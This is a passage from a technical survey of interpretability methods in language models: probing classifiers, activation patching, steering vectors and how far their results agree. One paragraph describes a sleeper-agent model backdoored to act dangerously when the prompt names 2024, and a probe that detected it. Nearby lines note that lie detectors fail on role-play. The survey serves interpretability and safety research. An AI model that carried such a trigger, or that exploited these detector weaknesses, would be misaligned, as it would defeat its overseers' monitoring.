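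*Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (Cho and Park, 2026) found the same gap between prediction and influence in three current models that accept sound, images and text. Each model answered multiple-choice questions about the same material, presented once as audio and once as an image, and sometimes chose different answers for the two formats. One set of classifiers identified three directions that carried the model's answer. Another identified two directions, outside those three, that helped predict whether the two answers would differ.

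The second set of directions predicts disagreement but does not seem to cause it. Shifting the activations along these directions changed the answers no more than shifting them along random directions. Shifting them along the answer directions did change the answers. When Cho and Park did this for only one of the two versions, they could create a disagreement, whereas the same shift in both versions mostly preserved agreement. The two predictive directions might reflect something like the difficulty of the question, which would make disagreement more likely without producing it.

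### Truth and the word "not"

Herrmann and Levinstein describe truth classifiers that failed on negated statements. This failure shows how the training data can determine what a classifier finds. A simple model of the failure explains why the classifiers' accuracy fell to around chance rather than near zero.

Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose that a language model stores $\tau$ along one direction and $\tau p$ along another. The second tells whether the statement would be true without the word "not". For plain statements the two are equal, as in the two-coordinate network, and a classifier with a preference for short weights gives each a weight of ½. Its score is then

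$$\tfrac{1}{2}\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau p$$

which equals $\tau$ for plain statements and zero for negated ones, so on negated statements it can only guess. A classifier that put all its weight on $\tau p$ would be wrong about every negated statement, and one that put it all on $\tau$ would be right about every one. Plain statements alone cannot distinguish between these classifiers.

In 2024 Bürger and colleagues reported that several language models have one direction for truth and another whose relation to truth reverses when a statement is negated. Training on both affirmative and negated statements lets a classifier find the general truth direction. This supports the view that the earlier classifiers failed because of their data, and that at least some models have a general feature for truth. It does not show that the models use that feature when generating text, or that the feature would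 still track truth if the statements changed in other ways. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that lie detectors still fail on role-play and spurious correlations, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for detectors aimed at particular targets.

A detector can also work extremely well without detecting what its name suggests. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and dangerously when it gives 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues took the difference between the model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. That direction identified the dangerous cases with an AUROC above 99 per cent, although they had used no examples of the dangerous behaviour to find it. MacDiarmid and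 colleagues think that the two kinds of prompt produced activations so far apart that many directions would have separated them, so the result may not show that the model represents its own bad intentions. If they are right, there is little reason to expect the detector to work on a model whose activations differ less between normal and dangerous behaviour.

### Untrained networks and a dead salmon

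An untrained network is a good comparison for claims about what a network learned, because it has learned nothing. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the activations and randomising the labels are equivalent controls. In practice, untrained networks usually keep some structure from their input, so the two comparisons can give different results.

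Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and replaced the layers above them with random ones. For grammatical relations, classifiers scored 80.9 per cent on the word vectors alone, 90.3 per cent on the first random layer and 94.0 per cent on the first trained layer. The random layer therefore gave almost three quarters of the trained layer's improvement over the word vectors. Random layers still mix each word with its neighbours, which helps a classifier. Description length, where lower is better, separated the two layers more clearly, with 106 kilobits for the random layer and 74 for the trained one, but the random layer still did much better than the word vectors, which took 175 kilobits.

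The same problem affects sparse autoencoders. In 2025 Heap and colleagues trained them on transformers with random parameters. They then used an automated test to score how well a short description predicts when each resulting direction is active. The scores were similar to those for trained transformers, probably because text is highly structured and some of that structure passes through random layers. For example, a direction that responds to legal vocabulary is a real regularity in the activations, but it may come from the text rather than from anything the transformer has learned. So a high interpretability score is evidence about training only if an untrained network scores lower.

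The 2025 paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases in which interpretability methods give plausible explanations of random networks. Its title refers to a 2009 study by Craig Bennett and colleagues, who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A scanner divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and researchers test each one for activity. If there are 8,000 volumes and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking active by accident, about eight will. The salmon showed a few "active" spots, which disappeared when Bennett's team corrected for the number of tests.

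The salmon comparison fits a researcher who tries hundreds of layers, properties and classifiers and reports the best result. It fits the random ELMo layers less well. The salmon's activity was noise, and a second scan would have shown it in different places. A random network does contain the information the classifier finds, and more data would confirm this. The mistake is to credit that information to training, which a researcher can avoid by comparing the results with those from the untrained network, but not by using a stricter statistical test.

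### What high accuracy establishes

A probing classifier's success on new data shows that some function in a stated class, such as linear functions, can predict the property from the network's activations with roughly the measured accuracy, on inputs like those in the test. This is a fact about the network that was true before anyone trained the classifier, and anyone with the model and the data can check it.

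A successful probe shows that a particular class of classifier can decode a property from a model's activations on a particular range of inputs. This is a narrower claim than "the model represents the property". For example, nonlinear classifiers could read the colours of discs from Othello-GPT although linear ones could not, and both results are correct. Similarly, the truth classifiers failed on negated statements, but they still showed that truth is decodable in statements without "not".

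For some purposes, it is enough to know that a classifier can recover a property from a model's activations. Suppose a company wants to share the activations of a model that reads job applications, and a simple classifier can recover the applicants' sex from them. The company then knows that anyone who receives the activations could do the same, whether or not the model uses the information and whether or not an untrained network would also have passed it on. If an applicant asks whether the model discriminated against her, both of those questions matter, and the company cannot answer either from the classifier's accuracy.

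## Whether patching reveals a component's role or produces the effect

Researchers usually intervene on a network's activations to find out whether it uses the information that a probing classifier recovers. In the two-coordinate network, patching each coordinate once is enough to find out. In a language model, researchers also have to choose where the replacement value comes from, which run to patch, and how to measure the effect. Different reasonable choices can lead to different accounts of what a component does. Some patches also put the network into a state it never reaches on its own, so the intervention may have created the effect.

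### The corrupted input and the metric

A patching experiment compares a clean prompt, which the model completes correctly, with a corrupted prompt, for which it no longer gives the correct answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways to corrupt a prompt. The first adds random noise to the vectors for the important words, as Meng and colleagues did in their study of factual recall. The second replaces those words with similar ones, such as "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum".

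In GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, researchers restored clean MLP activations five layers at a time at the last token of the subject's name. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they had corrupted the prompt with noise, but the peak was much weaker when they had swapped words instead. When they varied the number of layers restored at once, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. Someone who used only noise would therefore be much more confident that the model recalls facts in a few particular layers. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, swapping gave the sharper peak.

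To see why the methods differ, Zhang and Nanda looked at sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". Each attention module contains several heads, which move information separately. Wang and colleagues had found three "name mover" heads that copy whichever name they attend to. On ordinary sentences, these heads gave 58 per cent of their attention to "Mary". When the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the right answer becomes "John" and the heads switch to "John". When Zhang and Nanda instead added noise to the second "John", the heads gave 26 per cent of their attention to one name and 21 per cent to the other. This is tentative evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information from it.

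The result also depends on which word is corrupted. Corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers, while corrupting the two names at the start of the sentence revealed all three with almost every version of the method. The model uses the second "John" to identify which name is repeated, whereas the heads copy from the earlier names, so the two experiments trace different information.

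The metric can also hide a component. Two heads in GPT-2 Small make the correct name less likely. After the swap, the probability of that name was only 0.03, so restoring one of these heads could lower it by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, and they missed one of the two when they measured probability. They found both with the logit difference, which has no such floor. They recommend swapping words and measuring logit differences, which seems right for this task, although a logit difference still depends on which alternative answer the researcher subtracts. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found that the metric affected conclusions about whole circuits for this task more than any other single setting.

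### Restoring and destroying

Researchers can patch clean activations into a corrupted run to restore the answer, or corrupted activations into a clean run to destroy it. Two logic gates show why these experiments can disagree. Suppose components A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1, and an AND gate outputs 1 only if both are.

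| Experiment | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A in the corrupted run | Output rises from 0 to 1 | Output stays at 0 |
| Destroy A in the clean run | Output stays at 1 | Output falls from 1 to 0 |

The results for B are the same. Restoring tests whether a component is sufficient when everything else is corrupted, and destroying tests whether it is necessary when everything else is intact. Each component of the OR gate is sufficient but not necessary, so a researcher who only destroys will miss both. The reverse is true of the AND gate, whose components a researcher will miss by only restoring. Patching A and B together as well as separately shows which gate it is.

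Zhang and Nanda tested only restoring, but one of their results resembles a mild version of the AND gate. When they restored three, five or ten neighbouring MLP layers together, the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the layers' separate effects, respectively. Such an effect belongs to the group of layers, so assigning it to the middle layer would be a mistake.

Even two tests of whether a circuit is sufficient for a task can differ. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe two such tests. One corrupts every connection outside the circuit, so the clean signal can travel only through the circuit. The other restores the circuit's components in a corrupted run, which also lets the clean signal leave through connections outside the circuit, and these may contribute to the result. Miller and colleagues list six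 choices of this kind and found that no two of seven earlier studies made the same six. They conclude that a circuit's score depends on these choices as well as on the circuit.

### Zero, the average, or another input's value

The average activation is zero in the two-coordinate network but usually not in a language model, so setting an activation to zero in a language model can take it far from its normal states. Miller and colleagues explain that replacing an activation with its average, or with its value from another input, removes only the information that varies across the inputs in the experiment. For example, if the input sentences differ only in their names, the replacement doesn't remove information about their grammar.

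*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers labelled A and B. Yavuz chose 12 neurons, each a single coordinate of the activation inside an MLP, based on the effect of setting them to zero, and measured the answer margin, which is the logit of the correct letter minus the logit of the other letter.

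| Intervention | Fall in the answer margin |
|---|---|
| Set the 12 neurons to zero | 27% |
| Set 12 random neurons to zero | 0% |
| Use values from another question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Use values from another question with the other correct letter | −1% |
| Use the average over other capital questions | 0% |

The first two rows would normally be persuasive evidence that the chosen neurons help the model answer. The neurons also passed other common checks. Their separate effects added up almost exactly to their joint effect, and setting them to zero lowered the margin by 24 per cent on ten new questions. But each neuron's activation was almost the same on every question. A typical value was about 2.5, and a typical deviation from a neuron's average was 0.12. Setting the neurons to zero removed a nearly constant signal that the margin depended on, and there was no sign that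 this signal carried information about which city was the capital.

Both results are correct. The model needs these neurons to be close to their usual values, whichever of these questions it is answering. The neurons might still carry information that all the questions share, such as that the answer should be a letter. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions could not reveal this, because every replacement would carry the same information. A test would need values from a different kind of prompt.

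### How many neurons an effect needs

In a second study, Yavuz asked how much of a group is necessary for its effect. He started from a demonstration by the company Goodfire, which removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B and changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz tested smaller models on 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model has to know that the main character is Simba.

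Yavuz kept the questions that a model could answer and chose 12 neurons for each. He then replaced those neurons' activations with their activations on the question's first step alone, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz counted the answer as flipped if the model now gave "Simba" a higher logit than "Scar". Because 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test every subset.

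| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by patching all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by patching 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that flipped *The Lion King* | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Flipped by each of two subsets with no neuron in common | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The last row counts only questions where patching the full group flipped the answer. In most of these questions for Llama and Gemma, and in a few for Qwen, no neuron in the group was indispensable. Adding up the neurons' effects could produce this result, as could two separate mechanisms like those in the OR gate. Suppose that patching each of six neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the model's margin is 2.5, patching any three of them flips the answer, so the group contains two separate sets that each suffice. If the margin is 3.5, a flip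 takes four neurons, and any two sets of four must overlap.

Yavuz's results fit this explanation fairly well. The sum of the neurons' separate effects, scaled down somewhat, predicted most of the variation between subsets. Of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, 13 had two separate subsets that sufficed, compared with 4 of the 13 with larger margins. However, Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results. If the explanation is right, whether a neuron is necessary depends partly on how close the model already was to changing its answer.

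It is also unclear how much of the patching effect is specific to Simba. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from a different two-step question removed between 85 and 92 per cent of the typical margin. This usually did not flip the answer, but much of the effect must come from disrupting the correct answer. The chosen neurons were still fairly specific to their own question, since patching them in the same way on other questions had little effect.

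The study is small, with at most 11 two-step questions per model and no model larger than 1.7 billion parameters. For each question, Yavuz drew only one random group for comparison and intervened only at the last token. The 12 neurons had already been selected for strong effects, so other neurons might have the same effect. Yavuz judged the separate subsets by their logits and did not check what the models would write. The study is good evidence that a group can pass a random-neuron control without carrying information about the question, but the exact proportions may not hold for larger models.

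### Networks that compensate

Ablating a component can also cause other parts of the network to compensate. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 Small that take over when a researcher ablates the name movers. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model can cause another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so might encourage a network to develop backups.

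Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the logit of the correct answer, while a backup head adds nothing. When a researcher ablates the first head, the backup begins to add 2, so the logit falls by only 1. This drop understates what the first head contributes in the ordinary run, because the ablation itself activated the backup.

This differs from the OR gate, where both components are active in the ordinary run. Ablating one component gives a misleadingly small effect in both cases, but the intervention changes what the other component does only in the backup case. The researcher can detect this change by comparing the backup's activations before and after the ablation. The researcher can also patch only the direct connection between the first head and the output, so that the backup still receives the head's usual signal. This gives the head's direct contribution, 3. The ablation gives the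 net effect of losing the head, 1, which is more useful to someone who plans to remove it.

McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the logit of the most likely token. If these layers lower it less when an ablation has already reduced it, they too would make the ablated component look less important than it was.

### A patch that opens a new path

Compensation can hide a component's contribution. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the opposite problem, in which a patch seems to reveal a contribution that the ordinary run does not contain. Their example is a network that takes a number $x$ and computes

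$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

so its output is always $x$. The output never depends on $h_1$, and $h_2$ is always zero. In the ordinary run, $h_3$ seems to do all the work.

Researchers often suspect that a network stores a property along a direction that mixes several coordinates. They can patch along a direction $v$ of length 1 by changing only that part of the activation:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big((h' - h)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

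where $h'$ comes from the other run. Take a run with $x = 1$ and patch in values from a run with $x = 5$, so that $h' - h = (4, 0, 4)$. For $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the formula adds (2, 2, 0).

| Patch | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
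| along $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the output exactly as replacing $x$ would, although patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone does nothing. The size of the change depends on how much $h_1$ differs between the runs, and part of that change is added to $h_2$, which affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call $h_1$ disconnected and $h_2$ dormant, and say that the patch activates a dormant path.

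Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They used an automated search to find directions along which patching would make the model behave as if the two names at the start of the sentence had swapped places. They ran one search on the activations inside the layer 8 MLP and another on the residual stream after that layer. They then measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

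| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the MLP, the unread part is the part that has no effect on the layer's output. Many directions have no effect, because 3,072 numbers feed into only 768 outputs. For the residual stream, the unread part is what the name movers do not read. Removing the unread part greatly weakened the MLP patch but had little effect on the residual stream patch. Replacing the whole MLP activation even made the model slightly more confident of the correct name. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect does not depend on anything the MLP learned.

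### Whether it is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had helped develop the search method, reject the word "illusion". They think such directions reflect how the network distributes information. They also argue that $h_3$, the coordinate Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, would fail the test of removing the unread part. Only the part of $h_3$ that lies along (0, 2, 1) affects the output. When Wu and colleagues patch with that part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output rises from 1 to only 1.8, 20 per cent of the original effect.

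This calculation uses a vector shorter than 1, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. With the correct length, the patched activation is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so $h_3$ keeps its full effect. Wu and colleagues mistakenly write that correcting the length would make the result for $h_3$ worse. The supposedly illusory direction also keeps its full effect, because its readable part lies along (0, 2, 1) too. The test therefore does not wrongly reject $h_3$, but it cannot distinguish the two directions in this network.

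The small network is a weak example of an illusion for another reason. One can describe the same activations using the perpendicular directions (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 2) and (1, −1, −1). The first carries $x$ to the output, as $h_3$ did before, the second varies but has no effect, and the third is always zero. $h_3$ is then a mixture of a disconnected direction (the second) and a dormant one (the third). Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here. The patched activation (3, 2, 1) never occurs naturally, but this doesn't distinguish it from the result of patching $h_3$, which is (1, 0, 5) and never occurs naturally either.

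The case for an illusion is stronger in GPT-2 than in the small network, because information about the order of the names can bypass the MLP through the residual stream. Replacing the whole MLP activation gives the layer the values it would have if the names were swapped, whatever coordinates are used to describe them, but this did not move the model towards the other name. In the small network, information cannot bypass the layer, and replacing all of $h$ changes the output from 1 to 5.

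Makelov and colleagues admit that the MLP could contain two directions that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel out. The last two rows of the table for the small network show such a pair, with effects of +4 and −4. They consider such cancellation unlikely in GPT-2. They argue that similar directions should exist in almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and that it would be surprising if all those MLPs contained signals that cancelled. This argument is reasonable, but it does not rule out cancellation in a particular layer.

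Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP patch made the model choose the other name only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components may each contribute to the answer, so one can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer. Wu and colleagues' own results support this argument. Patching any single attention head in layer 8 never produced the intended answer, but leaving either of two particular heads out of a joint patch weakened its effect the most.

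They have a stronger objection to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues found directions that made GPT-2 XL replace one fact with another, such as "Paris" with "Rome". Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may have learned only to produce the other answer and might not work for any other pair.

The two groups agree about where GPT-2 Small stores the order of the names. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching gave the intended answer about 70 per cent of the time in the residual stream after layer 8 and about 4 per cent of the time in that layer's MLP. They traced most of the information to the layer's attention module. The groups still disagree about what a successful patch along a direction shows. As Wu and colleagues say, it shows that changing the activation in that way changes the output. But Makelov and colleagues are right that this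 is not enough to show that the model uses the direction in ordinary runs, and for the layer 8 MLP, the whole-activation patch is good evidence that it does not.

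## Steering vectors, and whether the three methods agree

A steering vector works if adding it changes the model's behaviour as intended. In the two-coordinate network, (2, 0) and (2, −7) work equally well although they point in very different directions, so success alone does not show which direction the network uses. If the same is true of language models, researchers cannot learn how a model represents politeness just by finding a vector that makes it more polite.

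### Additions that leave the effect unchanged

For small interventions, steering changes the output by approximately

$$\alpha J v$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each output for a small increase in each coordinate of the activation. If some vector $n$ satisfies $Jn = 0$, then $J(v + n) = Jv$, and $v + n$ has the same effect as $v$. In the two-coordinate network $J$ is (1, 0), so every vector of the form (0, $c$) is a harmless addition.

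The set of harmless additions depends on how much of the output has to stay the same. If only one logit difference on one prompt has to stay the same, $J$ has a single row, and in a model with 4,096 coordinates the harmless additions fill at least 4,095 dimensions. If every logit has to stay the same, $J$ has a row for each token in the vocabulary, which is usually far more rows than columns, and there may be no exactly harmless additions.

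Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that in practice very many different steering vectors have the same effect on a model's behavior. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a steering vector by averaging the difference in activations between the two prompts in each of 50 contrasting pairs. They then steered the model both with this vector alone and with a random perpendicular vector added to it, and used other models to score the resulting text for the trait.

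They compared the scores using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, $d$ averaged about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. With 50, it averaged above 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. They also compared the mean-difference vector with the direction in which the activations varied most. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones, ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but $d$ never exceeded 0.26.

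These experiments are weaker evidence than they seem, because a vector perpendicular to $v$ need not satisfy $Jn = 0$. In thousands of dimensions, almost any random vector is nearly perpendicular to $v$. The added vectors in the main test also had a length of only 1, and $v$ may have been much longer. A harmless addition would not have moved the logits, but when Venkatesh and Kurapath made the added vector as long as $v$ and measured logits instead of traits, it moved them 54 to 105 per cent as far as steering had.

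Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise that adding the perpendicular vector to $v$ changed the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length. But the replacement changes the activation about √2 times as much as the addition, because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to $v$. If the logits responded equally to every direction, the ratio would be about 1/√2, or 0.71. In Qwen it was between 0.67 and 0.73.

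Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of how many directions are harmless has a similar problem. Over 200 prompts, Llama's activations varied appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions, and Venkatesh and Kurapath treat the rest as having no effect on the output. In the two-coordinate network, however, the activations never vary along (1, −1), but adding (1, −1) raises the output by 1. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions without variation are the ones with $Jn = 0$.

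### Many prompts at once

The Jacobian of a language model also changes with the prompt. An addition is harmless on a whole set of prompts only if $J(x)\,n = 0$ for every prompt $x$ in the set, so enlarging the set can only rule out more additions. Suppose the two-coordinate network returned the first coordinate for some inputs and the second for others. Then $J$ would be (1, 0) for the first kind of input and (0, 1) for the second, and only the zero addition would be harmless for both.

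The proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath assumes that the additions to a steering vector that leave the output unchanged are the same for every prompt, so it doesn't settle whether testing more prompts would rule out more of them. In a hypothetical model with 4,096 dimensions, 69 prompts would rule out every dimension if each ruled out 60 new ones, but extra prompts would make no difference if they all ruled out the same 60. Real models are probably somewhere in between. Requiring the same output at later positions would rule out further additions, since attention carries the edited activation forward to other tokens.

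In their own test with several kinds of prompt, most effects stayed small when the topic or genre changed, but $d$ was about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original kind of prompt. They attribute these larger effects to greater variance in the scores for these traits. This is unconvincing because $d$ is already divided by the standard deviation.

There is good reason to think that many vectors can raise the same trait score, but not that they have the same effect on everything a model does. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports on several vectors that were all trained to reproduce the effect of a prompt. Methods that added a vector at every layer learned vectors with little similarity to one another, even in layers where the resulting activations were close to the prompted ones. Vectors trained for a single layer were more alike, but nearly perpendicular to the vectors that the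 all-layer methods learned for that layer. This is probably because a method that adds vectors at every layer can divide the effect among the layers in many ways.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Because $J$ depends on the prompt, one vector can also have opposite effects on different inputs. In 2024 Tan and colleagues tested mean-difference vectors on Llama 2 and Qwen chat models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) recounts that the vectors moved the models away from the intended behaviour on a significant portion of inputs. This was partly because the models favoured particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B". Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other, so the difficulty seems to come more from the behaviour or its dataset than from the model.

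*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that vectors built from several types of prompt all raised the average logit difference, but lowered it for between 29 and 43 per cent of samples. On the six datasets that were hardest to steer, they lowered it for about half. An average can hide these reversals. If a vector raises the logit difference by 3 on 65 per cent of prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest, the average still rises by 1.25.

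Steering worked better where the activation differences for individual training pairs pointed in similar directions. If each difference is rescaled to length 1 and $c$ is the average cosine similarity between two differences, then for a large sample the average similarity between one difference and the mean of them all is $\sqrt{c}$. That is 0.5 when $c$ is 0.25, but 0.2 when $c$ is 0.04, and the steering vector then hardly resembles the change that any one pair of prompts produced. Such a vector may be an average of several different things, even if a researcher calls it "the model's direction for sycophancy".

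### Why a good classifier can steer badly

Classifier weights and mean differences can point in different directions even when both are computed correctly. For example, suppose an activation is $h = (z + e,\; e)$, where $e$ is noise unrelated to the property $z$, and the output is the first coordinate. The weights (1, −1) recover $z$ perfectly because they subtract the noise. The mean difference is (2, 0), since only the first coordinate changes with $z$. It makes mistakes as a classifier when the noise is large, but it is a better steering vector, because a step of length 1 along it raises the output by 1, while an equal step along (1, −1) raises the output by only 0.71 and also changes the second coordinate.

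Haufe and colleagues pointed this out for brain recordings in 2014 and gave a way to convert one vector into the other, which is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations. If $z$ is +1 or −1 equally often and $e$ has variance $s^2$,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1+s^2 & s^2 \\ s^2 & s^2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is the direction of the mean difference.

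Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether this happens in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They computed a series of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference, $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each class and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that corrects for noise as a good classifier does, and a very large $\lambda$ gives the mean difference. To compare the directions fairly, they chose strengths at which each one disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

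For truthfulness and sentiment in all three models, the best direction for classifying was closer to the noise-correcting end than the best direction for steering was. The best classifiers had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. For truthfulness, steering along the best classifier's direction had 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of steering along the mean difference. For sentiment, the two directions steered about equally well, and directions in between had effects 27 to 56 per cent stronger than the mean difference. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text for classifying and steering, the advantage of the directions in between disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

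Sadeghi and Becker also used linear maps to transfer directions from one model to another, as Armstrong and colleagues had done. The classifiers kept 81 to 91 per cent of their above-chance performance. The mean differences kept 44 to 93 per cent of their steering effect, and did worse than the classifiers in 11 of 12 comparisons. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set in advance, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that a direction that classifies well in a second model will also steer it well.

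*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) comes closer to testing the explanation. It describes classifiers restricted to directions that strongly influence later computation. The restriction lowered median accuracy from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent but improved steering by a median of 17 per cent in Llama and 118 per cent in Gemma. The ordinary classifiers had therefore gained a little accuracy from directions that did almost nothing when added to the model's activations.

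### Truth and other properties

Truth was one of the first properties for which researchers noticed the gap between detection and steering. Marks and Tegmark compared classifiers that separated true from false statements with similar accuracy, and found that the mean difference affected the model's judgements more than trained weights did. Sadeghi and Becker cite a similar result from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods, in which the two kinds of direction could detect a concept equally well but differed in their effects. In one experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a classifier recovered the truth perfectly from a model's activations while the model was dealing with a "rival", but adding a little of the classifier's direction did not make the answers more truthful in two of the setups. Opposite effects might have cancelled out across trials, and this could be ruled out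 for only some of them.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) may be another case of a noise-correcting direction that classifies well and steers badly. The paper studies conflicting instructions, such as one that asks for JSON and another that asks for plain text. The direction that best separated the activations, an "IID mass-mean" direction, scored only 0.156 as a steering vector and made Llama-3.1-8B refuse or repeat itself. The average of the weights from four trained classifiers scored 0.530. In Marks and Tegmark's terminology, the IID version of a mean difference includes the correction for noise. If the paper instead uses the term for a plain mean difference, the result would show the reverse pattern.

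Other comparisons found agreement. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a direction fitted to separate right from wrong answers on 200 questions also affected correctness on 617 new ones. The effect specific to that direction was at least 4 percentage points in six models. The fitting method, partial least squares, starts from something close to the mean difference, which may be why the direction worked for both classification and steering. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) gives examples in which adding a classifier's weights as a steering vector, as with Othello-GPT, changed how a model described one feature of an image and left the rest of the description accurate.

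The closest agreement comes from *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which reads concepts from earlier activations using the model's own final step instead of a newly trained classifier. Across 24 families of concepts, how well this worked had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in each of five models. Steering had no effect on concepts that were present in the activations but not in a form the final step could read. This is roughly what one would expect if a classifier shows what the network uses only to the extent that it decodes activations the way the network does.

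### Patching against steering

A patch inserts a value from a real run, but a steering vector can be any length. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) measured how much this difference matters. They gave models ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, followed by a new word. In a second version of each prompt, they shuffled the answers, so that "dog" might appear with "gato" (cat). They then tried to restore the right answer in the shuffled version by changing the activation at the last token.

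The steering vector was a function vector, the average output of selected attention heads over prompts with correct examples. The table gives each intervention's effect as a percentage of the gain from patching that token at the chosen layer and every later one.

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in the activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
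| Add the steering vector | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Add the steering vector, shortened to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add other vectors of the same length as the steering vector | 17.5% to 66.5% | −31.6% to 8.5% |

The steering vector was 77 times as long as the natural change in activation in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Llama, the direction mattered as well as the length, since no other vector worked nearly as well. In Qwen, three other vectors did about as well or better. One was the function vector for a different task, and two came from the difference between the activations for the correct and shuffled prompts. Only a random vector was clearly weaker. Neither result suggests that steering put the model into the state it reaches when the examples are correct. The natural state might still have mattered at other positions, because later layers could still read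 the shuffled examples there.

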